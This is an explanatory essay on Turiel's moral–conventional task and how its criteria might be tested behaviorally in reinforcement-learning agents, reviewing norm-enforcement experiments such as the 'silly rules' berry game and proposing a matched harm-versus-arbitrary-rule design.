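# Testing learning agents for the moral–conventional distinction: Turiel's criteria as behavioral experiments

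## Turiel's task and the four criteria

The moral–conventional distinction is the difference between moral rules, such as those against hitting or stealing, and conventional rules, such as those about dress, table manners and how to address a teacher. In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel began to test whether young children notice it. He and his collaborators told a child about a small misdeed, asked whether it was wrong, and then asked whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it or if it happened in another country. By their fourth birthday, most children answered differently about hitting than about wearing pajamas to school. Psychologists call this interview the moral–conventional task. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, researchers have since given it to toddlers, adults, people of several nationalities and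 religions, autistic children and imprisoned psychopathic murderers.

Everyone on that list could answer questions, but many of the programs that computer scientists train by trial and error in simulated worlds, called agents, have no language. They move about, collect things, get in each other's way and sometimes punish one another. We don't yet know whether such agents would come to treat the two kinds of rule differently, as children do, and no published experiment seems to have tested them on all of Turiel's criteria. Designing one requires knowing exactly what Turiel measured and which view of children he was arguing against.

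### What Turiel set out to refute

Turiel studied under Lawrence Kohlberg, whose theory of moral development in stages drew on the work of Jean Piaget. Both men thought that young children understand rules only as something other people impose and enforce. Kohlberg held that when children between about two and a half and six call an act wrong, they mean little more than that it is likely to be punished. On this view, hitting and wearing pajamas to school differ for the child only in how much trouble they cause. Turiel called this the "differentiation model" because it holds that children come to distinguish morality from convention only later, as they mature.

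Turiel's doubts arose while he was working within Kohlberg's program. Nucci and Turiel (2009), in *Capturing the Complexity of Moral Development and Education*, recount how he tried to analyze the step from Kohlberg's fourth stage to the fifth, when people supposedly stop confusing morality with social convention. The step did not fit that description, and children as young as four already distinguished the two.

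Turiel needed a way to tell from a child's answers whether the child was making a moral or a conventional judgment. He drew on a long philosophical debate about what makes a judgment moral. R. M. Hare had held that moral rules are universalizable, which Turiel took to mean that they apply to everyone in similar circumstances, including people in other places and at other times. Alan Gewirth had held that moral obligations are categorical, meaning that they bind people regardless of their own wishes or an institution's practices, so on his view a school principal could not cancel one.

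Philosophers never agreed on either idea. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Turiel built his test on a few of the contested proposals without settling the dispute. That is a good way to start an experiment, but it makes his criteria hypotheses about what distinguishes a moral judgment, and psychologists still disagree about whether the criteria occur together.

### How the interview runs

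Stich (2024), in *The Cognitive Science of Moral Judgment and the Tower of Babel Problem*, breaks the core of the interview into four steps. The interviewer first tells a short story suited to the child's age. In the standard moral example, one child pushes another off a swing because he wants to use it himself; in the standard conventional example, a child comes to school in pajamas. The interviewer then asks whether that was OK, avoiding the word "moral". Next, the interviewer asks about the same act in a distant town, in a foreign country the child has heard of, when the grandparents were young, and a hundred years from now. Finally, the interviewer removes the prohibition by supposing that the teacher or the principal says there is no rule against the act.

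Turiel's interviewers also asked for a reason, and many studies add a rating of how bad the act was. In *No Fair!*, for example, Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026) taught four-year-olds to rate acts by pointing to a nine-point scale from "very, very bad" to "very, very nice".

That makes four measures. The last two columns give the answers that children in the classic studies typically gave.

| Criterion | Definition | A typical question | Pushing a child off a swing | Pajamas at school |
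|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority independence | The person holds the act wrong even if no rule forbids it or the person in charge permits it | "Would it be OK if your teacher … said there was no rule against it?" | Still wrong | OK, if the teacher says so |
| Generality | The person holds the act wrong in other groups, places and times as well | "Would it be OK when your grandparents were kids?" | Still wrong | Depends on the place and time |
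| Seriousness | How bad the person holds the violation to be | "How nice or bad is that?" | Usually worse | Usually less bad |
| Justification | The reason the person gives for why the act is wrong | Why was it wrong? | Someone got hurt, or it was unfair | There is a rule, or people expect otherwise |

Turiel and his colleagues call the answers about authority and generality "criterion judgments" and use them to classify a child's view of an act as moral or conventional. If a child says that the push was wrong, and would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it or if it happened at another school, the researchers record a moral judgment. If the child says that the pajamas were wrong but would be fine with permission or in another place, they record a conventional one.

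Authority independence and generality are formal criteria, meaning that they don't limit what a rule can be about. Somebody could believe that eating fish is wrong everywhere and that no authority can permit it, and this belief would meet both criteria even if it involved no victim. Justifications bring in harm. Researchers sort the reasons children give into categories, with harm, injustice and rights on one side and custom, coordination, the orders of authorities and the threat of punishment on the other.

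Turiel thought that children's justifications and their criterion judgments were causally linked. A child sees one person hit another, sees that it hurts the victim, and concludes that hitting is wrong without needing to be told a rule. A justification such as "because it hurts" is therefore evidence of where a judgment came from, while the criterion judgments are evidence only of its form.

Seriousness is a weaker criterion for defining the moral. People do rate moral transgressions as worse on average, but Stich notes that Turiel's own group reported exceptions. For example, participants judged wearing pajamas to school, a breach of convention, to be more serious than stealing a pencil, a moral offense. Judith Smetana, one of Turiel's closest collaborators, therefore denied that seriousness helps determine whether a transgression is moral or conventional. She and her colleagues gave almost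 as little weight to judgments about how much punishment someone deserves, because they held that every rule violation is by definition punishable.

Richard Shweder, an early critic of Turiel, did not accept this and put both seriousness and punishment into a rival questionnaire. Stich complains that psychologists then compared its results with those from Turiel's task as if the two measured the same thing. This matters for experiments on agents because how heavily an agent punishes is one of the easiest things to record, but it corresponds to the criterion that carries the least weight.

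### What the children did and said

Some of the classic evidence comes from a study of three- to five-year-olds in ten preschools around Santa Cruz, California. Nucci and Turiel (1976) reported early results in *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children*. A pair of researchers visited each school for two 90-minute sessions. One tape-recorded a description of each transgression and noted who responded to it and how. The other found a child who had seen it and asked about it. The researchers counted the child's view as moral if the child said the act was wrong whether or not there was a rule, and as conventional if the child said it was wrong only where a rule existed.

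A judge who did not know the hypothesis then classified the same events from the written descriptions. The judge decided whether someone had suffered an injustice, such as an injury or a loss, or whether the act had only upset the social order, as making a mess or jumping rope indoors does. Judge and child agreed on 43 of 46 events. *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children* (Nucci and Turiel, 1978), the published version of the study, reported lower agreement, at 83 percent. Guessing would produce agreement on about half of the events. The children were talking about events they had just seen, which makes the result more impressive than answers about a story.

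The observers' notes matter at least as much for anyone thinking about learners that cannot talk. The 1976 paper covers 98 events from the first four schools, 48 of them moral and 50 conventional. Children responded to 82.5 percent of the moral transgressions, and the children who responded were nearly always the victims. They cried, they gave angry orders, and about a third of the time they answered physically, for instance by hitting the offender. Conventional transgressions got a very different reception. An adult was the only one to respond to all but four of them, usually with a command or a request, and in three of those four cases the child who spoke up was copying an adult. (The contrast softened a little in the full study, where adults responded to moral transgressions as often as children did.)

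The adults reacted about as strongly to conventional transgressions as to moral ones, with average intensity scores of 1.45 and 1.42. The 1976 paper reproduces one teacher's tirade at a boy who had been drawing where he should not. Nucci and Turiel concluded that children cannot be learning the difference between the two from the strength of the adult reaction.

These figures count against Kohlberg, but only weakly, because they are preliminary and come without statistical tests. A child who learned only from how severely adults punish an act could not tell crayon marks from a punch. But children can also notice who does the punishing. Victims hit back and teachers mostly do not, so even a learner who attended only to punishment could distinguish the two kinds of act.

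Later interview studies mostly supported Turiel's findings. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* reports more than 100 studies in this tradition. Three-year-olds usually say that hitting is wrong even if teachers or parents allow it, "because it hurts", but that calling the teacher by her first name is fine if she agrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Smetana's 1981 study among those that found the pattern in participants from toddlers to adults. Tisak, Crane-Ross and colleagues varied the authority question in *Mothers' and Teachers' Home and School Rules*. They told 95 preschoolers, first graders and third graders about an act that a mother permitted and a teacher prohibited, or the reverse, and asked whom the child in the story should obey and whether either adult had the right to decide. The early studies used easy moral examples, which, as *Harm, Affect, and the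 Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007) notes, almost always involved a victim who had clearly come to harm.

The pattern does not appear in every sample, even with easy examples. Yucel and colleagues asked 30 four-year-olds the authority question about each act that the child had already called bad. The children said the act would still be "not okay" with the teacher's permission in 70 percent of the moral cases and 64 percent of the conventional ones, a gap that chance could easily produce. Yet they rated hitting, pushing and hair-pulling as clearly worse than wearing pajamas to school. They distinguished the two kinds of rule by seriousness but not by authority, the opposite of what Turiel's account predicts. The sample was small, and failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that there is none. But an earlier study from the same research group found the same thing at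 the same age, so the result shouldn't be dismissed. Authority independence looks like a real tendency across the literature, but not one that every group of four-year-olds will reliably show.

### Agents that learn from reward

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a program by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, the reward. Over a great many attempts it adjusts its behavior so as to collect more reward in total. What it ends up with is a policy, a mapping from what it observes to what it does. In symbols, a policy π assigns a probability π(a | o) to each action a when the agent observes o, and training shifts those probabilities so as to raise the expected value of

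r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less than immediate ones.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time in a shared environment, so each has to adapt as the others change. Some of these environments allow sanctions, in which one agent lowers another's reward in response to what the other agent did.

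Suppose, as a made-up example, that an agent gains 1 point by shoving a neighbor away from some food, and that a shove draws a sanction of 4 points with probability p. The shove is then worth 1 − 4p points on average, so the agent does better not to shove once p exceeds one quarter. If the forbidden act is instead picking a harmless berry, with the same gain and the same sanction at the same probability, its value is also 1 − 4p. The neighbor's loss appears nowhere in the calculation. An agent that cares only about its own reward is therefore almost exactly Kohlberg's young child, because as far as its learning goes, a wrong act is one that gets it punished. Turiel refuted this as a description of children, but it is the natural first guess about these agents. If they do come to treat the two rules differently, the difference has to come from something this calculation leaves out.

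### Why use agents that have never read anything

It would be much easier to give the interview to a language model, which can answer in words, but its answers would prove very little. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people condemn cruelty and treat dress codes as local custom, so it could reproduce the distinction without having any use for it. Harm rules forbid acts that lower another agent's welfare, while arbitrary rules forbid acts that affect nobody apart from the sanctions they attract. If agents that had never read human text came to treat these two kinds of rule differently, they could not have copied the distinction from human language. Their behavior would be some evidence that the distinction is a natural abstraction, a concept that many different learners would come to use because the structure of the world makes it useful.

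The result would also bear on Turiel's theory. Nucci and Turiel deny that they consider the distinction innate, and say that children construct it from their social experience. Agents of this kind have little besides social experience. People would still influence them by designing the environment and choosing what earns reward, and a careless designer could build the distinction in.

### The translation problem

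In Turiel's task, children answer hypothetical questions, but these agents can only act. An interviewer can ask a child whose school forbids pushing whether pushing would be OK at a school without that rule. To test an agent, the experimenter has to build the second school and put the agent in it. The agent may keep learning there, so that its behavior eventually reflects the new school rather than what it learned before. Its behavior is also more ambiguous than a child's answer of "not OK." An agent that still doesn't push its neighbor after the rule is gone may be acting out of habit, or because pushing is no longer rewarded, or because it hasn't yet discovered that anything has changed. Even children's judgments and actions don't always match. Yucel and colleagues point out that three-year-olds endorse equal sharing, and that young children often fail to share equally themselves.

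Researchers have already studied norms in children without asking them questions. *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims* describes experiments in which children from around three years of age protest, unprompted, when someone else breaks a rule. An agent that sanctions a rule-breaker does something similar. But the children protested at breaches of simple game rules as well as at harm to others, so protest alone does not distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. The experimenter would have to observe how the protest changes when the authority withdraws the rule, when the group is different, or when the act no longer hurts anybody.

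Authority independence, generality and seriousness could each appear as a difference in conduct, so behavioral substitutes for them are at least possible. Justification is harder to replace because it is a reason someone puts into words, and an agent without language can at most behave as though harm were its reason.

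## Existing experiments in which learning agents enforce rules on one another

A behavioral test of Turiel's criteria requires a world in which agents can break rules and breaking them has consequences. Researchers described at least three such worlds between 2020 and 2024. They were studying other questions, such as why human societies have so many pointless rules or how a newcomer picks up local customs, and none of them set out to compare moral rules with conventional ones. Still, these early systems contain most of the parts that a test would need.

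### The berry game

The most useful of these worlds is a foraging game. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) first described it, and *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), by the same group, is the published version. The agents live on a small flat map scattered with berries. Each agent sees a 15-by-15 patch of colored pixels centered on itself, and can turn, take a step, or fire a "punishing beam" at a nearby agent. It starts with no knowledge of what the pixels or actions mean. A population has 12 agents, each with its own neural network, and the game draws 8 of them for each 1,000-step episode.

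Berries come in 24 colors and grow back fast, so the agents hardly compete for them. Each berry is normally worth 4 points. Pink berries are poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats one, each berry it eats earns it only 1 point. No agent can see whether it or any other agent is poisoned.

The poison costs far more than the berry is worth. Suppose, as an illustration, that an agent eats a berry every five steps. The agents in this game discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so the loss of 3 points per berry, starting 100 steps from now, comes to

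3 × (1/5) × (0.99¹⁰⁰ + 0.99¹⁰¹ + …) ≈ 22 points,

against the 4 points gained. An agent that understood this would never touch a pink berry. The trouble is finding out, because by the time its rewards drop the agent has eaten about 20 other berries, any of which could be to blame. Computer scientists call this a credit assignment problem. The training procedure probably made it worse, since it fed experience to the networks in stretches of 100 steps, and a pink berry and its effect would not have fallen within the same stretch.

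A rule in this world is a list of forbidden berry colors. When an agent eats a forbidden berry, the environment marks it by changing its color. The other agents can see this change, but the marked agent can't. An agent that hits a marked agent with its beam removes the mark and gains 35 points. It loses 20 points for firing the beam, so it still comes out ahead.

| Event | Agent that acts | Agent that is hit | Whole group |
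|---|---|---|---|
| Eats a berry | +4, or +1 if poisoned | no change | +4 or +1 |
| Hits an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Hits a marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

The calculation for the hypothetical shove and sanction discussed earlier also applies to these payoffs. If a forbidden berry is harmless and the chance of being punished for eating it is p, eating it is worth 4 − 35p points on average. The agent therefore does better to leave the berry alone when p exceeds 4/35, or about 11 percent.

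Köster and colleagues trained separate populations under three conditions. In the "no rules" condition, no berry was forbidden and punishing never earned a reward. In the "important rule" condition, the pink berry was forbidden. In the "silly rule" condition, the pink berry was forbidden and an arbitrary rule also forbade one harmless berry. Breaking either rule brought the same mark and the same payoffs.

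### What the populations learned

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, and the time they spent poisoned did not fall over training. Under either set of rules it fell quickly, because other agents punished an agent with the beam soon after it ate the berry, while the poison took 100 steps to act. After early training, groups with either set of rules also earned more total reward than groups without rules, even with the losses from punishment counted.

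Surprisingly, populations with the pointless extra rule earned higher total rewards in the middle of training than populations with only the useful rule. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared 15 populations under each set of rules. The populations with the extra rule were ahead in the fourth period (t(28) = 3.94, p = 0.0005), the fifth (t(28) = 3.26, p = 0.003) and the sixth (t(28) = 2.43, p = 0.022). The first two differences remain significant after correction for ten comparisons, but the third does not.

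Köster and colleagues explain this result by practice. The agents first stopped hitting unmarked neighbors, which leaves everyone worse off. Then they got better at hitting marked ones, and only after that did they start to leave forbidden berries alone, since agents have no reason to obey a rule that nobody enforces competently. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate. A second forbidden berry produces more violators to practice on, so the group learns to punish sooner, and fast, reliable punishment teaches everyone to avoid the poisonous berry. Late in training, the agents with two forbidden berries ate fewer forbidden berries in total than the agents with one.

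This explanation is plausible and fits the order of events, but the correlation supporting it is solid only in the populations without a silly rule. Across these 15 important-rule populations, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent much less time poisoned in the second fifth (r = −0.79, p = 0.0004). In the silly-rule populations, the link was weaker and could easily be chance (r = −0.39, p = 0.15). Those populations all punished a lot and suffered little poisoning, so there was less variation to correlate.

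In the 2020 preprint, Köster and colleagues also varied the number of players from 6 to 10, the number of berry types from 16 to 28 and the poison's delay from 50 to 150 steps. Each of these changed how much the silly rule helped (F(4,58) = 3.14, p = 0.02 for players; F(3,52) = 2.98, p = 0.04 for berry types; F(4,60) = 4.36, p = 0.004 for delay). They had predicted that the rule would help more in worlds that were crowded or where the poison was harder to detect, and it tended to. But the benefit did not rise steadily with any of the three settings, and for players it peaked at 8, the number in the standard game, so I would not rely on its size in a differently built world.

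The preprint also reports that enforcement differed in stability. Some of the important-rule populations learned to punish accurately but later went back to punishing unmarked agents, which did not happen in any of the silly-rule populations.

### Why have silly rules at all?

The phrase "silly rules" comes from an earlier, 2019 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield, who gave a different argument for such rules. As Köster and colleagues recount it, members of a group need to know whether the group still enforces the rules that matter. If it doesn't, they may be better off leaving for a safer but less rewarding life elsewhere. Violations of important rules may be too rare for members to learn much from them. If the group also has many undemanding rules about clothes and gestures, members have constant chances to see whether violators are punished. In the 2019 simulation,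 groups with enough silly rules were better at keeping their members after a sudden drop in confidence in enforcement, provided the rules were undemanding.

On that account silly rules give agents information, and in the berry game they give agents practice. Both explanations depend on agents enforcing silly and important rules alike. If people punished only the breaches that mattered, watching them enforce a dress code would not show how they would respond to theft. Turiel's children said they treated the two kinds of rule differently, but a child can think a dress code revocable and still object when someone breaks it today. A well-functioning group of these agents would punish breaches of both kinds equally anyway, so equal punishment does not prove that the agents cannot tell the rules apart.

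An arbitrary rule gives agents extra practice at punishing, which changes how well they learn the other rule in the same world. If an experimenter trained one population under a harm rule alone and another under a harm rule plus an arbitrary one, the two could treat harm differently only because the second had more practice at punishing.

### Questioning an agent without words

In the published version, Köster and colleagues added a set of probes that come closer to Turiel's interview than the rest of this work. They copied each agent at 20 points in its training and switched off learning in the copies. They placed each copy in a room containing only a berry or a marked agent, and counted the steps until it ate the berry or fired at the marked agent, up to a limit of 30. They repeated each probe 20 times and interpreted a quick approach as a strong preference.

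With its learning switched off, the agent cannot adapt during the test, which removes one of the problems of translating the interview into behavior. (The price is that it also can't discover that anything has changed.)

The results matched those of the full game. Agents from both rule conditions had learned to avoid the pink berry, while agents from the no-rules condition had not. Agents trained with the silly rule avoided pink more strongly and fired at a marked agent sooner than those from the important-rule condition. Early readiness to punish again correlated with later avoidance of the poison, clearly in the important-rule condition (r = −0.86, p < 0.0001), but the correlation was weaker and not statistically significant in the silly-rule condition (r = −0.46, p = 0.085).

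In the probes, agents that had lived under the silly rule also avoided the harmless forbidden berry when no one was there to punish them, even though the rule served no purpose. They had learned that the berry's color leads to punishment, and with learning switched off they couldn't discover that the punishment had stopped. Obeying a rule when alone is therefore not evidence that an agent treats it as moral, though the same behavior in a child might suggest that she believes in the rule regardless of authority. Evidence would have to come from a difference in how agents treat two rules they have learned equally well.

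### Nobody else is hurt by a poisoned berry

It would be a mistake to use the important rule as a stand-in for a moral rule, because the poison harms only the agent that eats it. The rule is prudential, like a rule against touching a hot stove, and an agent that cared only about its own reward would have every reason to follow it. When a neighbor eats a pink berry, bystanders lose nothing and even gain an opportunity, because the neighbor is now marked and worth 15 points to whoever hits it first. Breaking a rule in the berry game has no victim, whereas in the Santa Cruz preschools the children who responded to a moral transgression were nearly always its victims.

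The agents probably couldn't tell the important rule from the silly one. Köster and colleagues note that the two rules are "isomorphic" to agents that have not learned how the poison works, meaning that both have the same structure from the agents' perspective. Agents in the no-rules condition never learned to avoid the poison, even though they ate pink berries throughout training. Agents that were punished for eating pink berries and soon stopped had even less opportunity to learn about the poison. They most likely learned only that eating pink or the harmless forbidden color led to punishment. Enforcers had even less information for distinguishing the rules, because the mark and the reward were identical for both violations.

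Köster and colleagues compared the rule conditions with one another but report no statistical test of whether agents that lived under both rules treated the two forbidden berries differently. A moral–conventional experiment would need that comparison. Even then, a difference would show only that the agents had learned how the poison affected them. A usable version would keep the marks and the beam but replace the poison with an act that harms a neighbor.

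The motive to punish is also built into the game. The environment gives enforcers a large reward for punishing anyone it has marked, and Köster and colleagues say they have not shown how such punishment would arise by itself. This is a reasonable simplification for studying how rules spread, but it means that an enforcer's behavior in this game reveals only what the experimenter chose to reward.

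### Learning what the group disapproves of

In the berry game, the experimenter writes the rules. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) introduces an agent called the Classifier Norm Model, designed so that agents could arrive at their own rules. It gives an ordinary learner a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent is looking at, and a built-in incentive to punish when the group would.

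The classifier learns from a public record. Whenever one agent has another within range of its beam, the system notes what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and gets the label 1. Holding fire counts as approval and gets the label 0. Every agent can read every entry, as if gossip traveled instantly, and each trains its own classifier to predict the label from the picture. If the classifier puts the probability of disapproval at Ψ, the agent receives an extra reward for its own behavior:

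- +α if it fires and Ψ is at least 0.5,
- −β if it fires and Ψ is below 0.5,
- 0 if it does not fire.

In the main experiments, the penalty β was twice the bonus α. In one of the two games, a cleaning game, an agent gained 1 point, the value of an apple, for punishing in line with the group and lost 2 points for punishing against it. The beam froze its target for 25 steps and left a mark. A second hit while the mark lasted took 10 points from the target and removed it from the game for another 25 steps.

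In both games, agents are tempted to let others do the work, but they also need to agree on which work to do. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents can replant berries in red, green or blue, and a color grows faster the more of it there is. Half of the agents prefer red and half prefer green, so they all gain from settling on one color but disagree about which. The cleaning game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, has two kinds of pollution, and apples grow best if all the agents clean up the same kind. Agents take on the color of the work they last did and turn gray when they have been eating without working, so freeloaders are easy to spot.

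Groups of these agents did better than ordinary learners in both games, over 20 runs of Allelopathic Harvest and 10 of the cleaning game. In Allelopathic Harvest, the leading color came to fill more than half of the berry patches on average, and rewards rose by more than the reward lost to punishment. The agents fired the beam about as often as ordinary learners in that game and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement did not come from punishing less. Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that the agents were using the beam differently. They describe a bandwagon effect, in which the classifiers learn a weak accidental pattern in early punishments and strengthen it, and soon every agent follows it. Sometimes the effect favored blue, which no agent preferred.

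Vinitsky and colleagues then tested changes to the design, running the cleaning game ten times for each. In the standard version, they stopped the classifier from learning after a fixed number of steps. When they let it keep learning, rewards rose sharply at first and then fell. They are not sure why, but once a behavior has died out, the classifier may forget that the group disapproved of it because it gets no more examples. Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with access to the public record. Setting both the bonus and the penalty to 0.9 reduced rewards slightly but kept most of the advantage.

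These games are closer to a moral–conventional experiment than the berry game in one respect, because some of the violations affect others. An agent that eats apples and never cleans leaves fewer apples for the rest. But the games mix moral and conventional wrongs. Planting green where everybody else plants red harms the others by slowing the red harvest, but only because the group happened to settle on red. Similarly, driving on the left is dangerous in a country where the convention is to drive on the right. Nothing in either game is forbidden purely because it hurts someone or purely because the group says so.

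The sanctions are also a poor measure of how wrong an act is, because the record shows only whether an agent fired its beam. Ψ measures how predictably the group punishes an act, so an act with a Ψ of 0.95 isn't necessarily more serious than one with a Ψ of 0.6. A group could punish a trivial offense every time. Some beam-firing also isn't disapproval in the ordinary sense. Agents can use the beam to drive a rival away from a berry, and Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may at first have learned a rule of roughly that kind.

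Stopping the classifier's learning causes another difficulty. Until then, the agent disapproves of whatever the group disapproves of, because its designers defined disapproval that way. Afterwards, it still receives a bonus for punishing the same things, even if every other agent has stopped punishing them. Its other behavior can still change, but its standard of right and wrong is fixed, whether that standard concerns freeloading or the color blue. The agent could therefore appear to have firm moral convictions about everything it punishes.

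### Learning rules by watching

Agents can also learn rules without anyone punishing them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that infer which rules would explain others' behavior. If an agent walks past ripe apples on someone else's land, it gives up a reward, so the learner becomes more confident that there is a rule against taking them. The learner starts with a list of 68 possible rules and updates its confidence in each by Bayes' theorem, assuming that everyone shares the same rules and mostly follows them.

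They call the setting a norm-augmented Markov game. A Markov game is the standard mathematical description of several agents acting in a changing world, with a reward for each agent at every step. The augmentation consists of the agent's beliefs about rules and a cost for breaking a rule it believes in. Written out for separate rules, the agent's reward becomes

r′ = r − Σ P(ν) · C(ν) · ν(h),

where r is the ordinary reward, P(ν) is the agent's confidence that the rule ν is in force, C(ν) is how much breaking it would bother the agent, and ν(h) is 1 if the agent's behavior so far, h, breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. To take made-up numbers, if an apple is worth 1 and C is 2, the agent takes the apple as long as it is less than 50 percent sure of the rule against it. (In the experiments the agents used shortcuts. They either obeyed every rule above a confidence threshold or drew a sample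 of rules to obey for a few steps at a time.)

The world has apples, a river that gets dirty, marked territories and three visible roles. Three experienced agents followed five rules, including ones about cleaning the river and paying the agent that cleaned it. A newcomer watched them and learned most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas trial-and-error learners had needed millions. It was less sure that farmers must pay cleaners, with an average confidence of 0.4, apparently because farmers had to chase their cleaner around the map to pay and often failed.

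By the end, the newcomer had found 83 percent of the real rules on average, but only 32 percent of the rules it was confident about were real. Some of the false rules matched real ones except for a number. Others came from coincidence. The cleaners kept the river from getting very dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone move about while the river was filthy, and it concluded that moving about then was forbidden. An agent that infers rules from what others don't do will mistake the mere absence of an action for a prohibition, so an experimenter has to check which rules the agent believes exist before testing whether it distinguishes two of them.

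Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then tested whether rules survive as agents are replaced. They started with groups of six agents, half of them experienced, and replaced each agent at the end of its life span with a novice in the same role that believed in hardly any rules. A ban on eating too many apples survived this turnover even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Duties tied to a role, such as cleaning the river, did not reliably survive even when agents lived for 600 steps. Novices had fewer agents to learn these duties from, and an agent that stopped sampling a duty halfway through would drop it and so set a bad example. To test generality, the setup would also need agents that bring rules of their own into a group that lacks them, but its novices arrive with almost none.

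In a final experiment, three learners with no established rules to copy agreed on a set by trying out rules and watching one another. Many of these rules served no purpose. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute this to the built-in penalty for breaking a rule, which sustains useless rules as well as useful ones. Arbitrary rules can therefore become established without enforcers.

None of these experiments include sanctions, though the framework would allow them, so an experimenter can't remove the enforcers and see which rules the agents still follow. The larger obstacle is that the experimenter decides in advance how much each rule matters to the agent by setting its cost, C(ν). If every rule has the same cost, the agent will be as reluctant to wear the wrong color as to rob a neighbor, other things being equal. If rules against harm have a higher cost, the agent will treat them differently because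 the experimenter set that cost.

These agents also start with their concepts built in, because they choose among rules written in a small formal language that already contains terms for territory, dirt and roles. This makes them quicker than a neural network trained on pixels and makes their beliefs easier to read. But an experiment with agents that pick their rules from a list cannot show that learners would find a category such as harm for themselves.

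## Building two rules that differ only in whether they harm others

With a few changes, the berry game could serve as a common setting for behavioral tests of Turiel's criteria. The poison in the original game hurts only the agent that eats it. Two forbidden berries would replace it: eating one takes points from a neighbor, and eating the other affects nobody. The ban on the first berry is a harm rule, and the ban on the second is an arbitrary rule. The same agents live under both rules, and the experimenter compares how they treat each one. This design is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

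### Matching the two berries

The acts in the classic interviews differ in much more than harm. A child who pushes somebody off a swing gets the swing, the push is over in a second, and the victim is certain to notice. A child who wears pajamas to school gains very little, and the pajamas stay in view all day. An agent that treats these acts differently might be responding to the reward, the visibility or the presence of a witness. The two berries therefore have to be alike in everything except the harm.

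| What to match | How to match it | What could otherwise pass for a response to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation | Every berry, forbidden or not, gives the eater 2 points | Agents avoid the less rewarding berry |
| Chance of detection | An agent can eat a forbidden berry only when another agent is close by | Harm always has a witness, the victim |
| Size of sanction | A hit costs the violator 35 points for either berry | Agents avoid the more expensive violation |
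| Visibility | Each violation leaves its own mark, equally bright and equally long-lasting | Enforcers find one kind of violator more easily |
| Frequency | Both berries are equally common and grow back equally fast | Agents get more practice with one rule |

Separate marks depart from the original game, where enforcers could not tell the violations apart. Frequency is also harder to match than the table suggests, because equal numbers of berries only give equal opportunities for violations. If agents start avoiding one berry sooner, they will see fewer violations of that rule and get less practice at punishing them, so the experimenter has to count violations as well as berries.

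The red berry should be harmful and the blue one harmless in half of the populations, and the reverse in the other half. The colors of the marks should be swapped independently of the berry colors. A network that learns from pixels may find red easier to pick out, and averaging over the two halves cancels that advantage. Each population should count as a single data point, since its members learn from one another.

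Matching can't remove one influence on the results. Köster and colleagues point out that agents may confuse two rules when punishment works the same way for both, because a network can carry over what it learned from one to the other. This would push the agents toward treating the two berries alike, so finding no distinction would be weaker evidence than finding one.

### When is a rule arbitrary?

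A rule can look pointless to an experimenter and still matter to the agents, so the design needs a definition that can be checked. An act is arbitrary if exchanging its label with that of a permitted act leaves every payoff except sanctions unchanged. In symbols, let mⱼ be what agent j earns apart from sanctions, s the state of the world and x the actions of all the agents. Let φ be the exchange of labels, which turns blue berries into green ones, eating blue into eating green, and the reverse. Eating the forbidden blue berry is arbitrary if

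mⱼ(φ(s), φ(x)) = mⱼ(s, x) for every agent j,

and if the exchange also leaves the workings of the world unchanged apart from the marks, so that no difference appears later on.

The harmless berry passes this test. The harmful one fails because a neighbor loses points when somebody eats it but loses nothing when somebody eats a permitted berry. The poisonous berry of the original game would also fail, but only because it reduces the eater's own later rewards. A harm rule therefore has to forbid a berry that lowers another agent's payoff when eaten.

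Researchers already use symmetries of this kind to help agents cooperate with strangers. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer et al., 2020) describes a game in which two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9, but the players score only if they choose the same one. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine, but an agent from another training run will probably have settled on a different one. Choosing among the nine at random earns about 0.11 on average, so two strangers do better by choosing the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out. Other-play finds such solutions by training each agent with partners whose labels have been shuffled.

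Hu and colleagues define a symmetry as a relabeling of states, actions and observations that leaves the game's dynamics and rewards the same, and they call whatever it changes "payoff irrelevant." The definition of an arbitrary act applies the same idea after setting sanctions aside. It must check each agent's reward separately, because the agents don't share one reward as the players in other-play do. Suppose a berry gives the eater 8 points and takes 6 from a neighbor. The group gains 2 points, the same as from a harmless berry worth 2, so a test of the total would classify this theft as arbitrary. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trace the formal idea to earlier work on a broader class of games that need not be cooperative. They also disprove Hu and colleagues' claim that other-play is always the optimal method,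 but this correction concerns the training method and does not affect the definition of a symmetry.

The definition is too broad because it would count the rule about which side of the road to drive on as arbitrary. Nobody's payoff would change if everyone switched sides, but a single driver who switched would cause a crash. The experiment should therefore add a second condition, that nobody's payoff changes when a single agent switches to the permitted act while the others carry on as before. The harmless berry meets this condition too.

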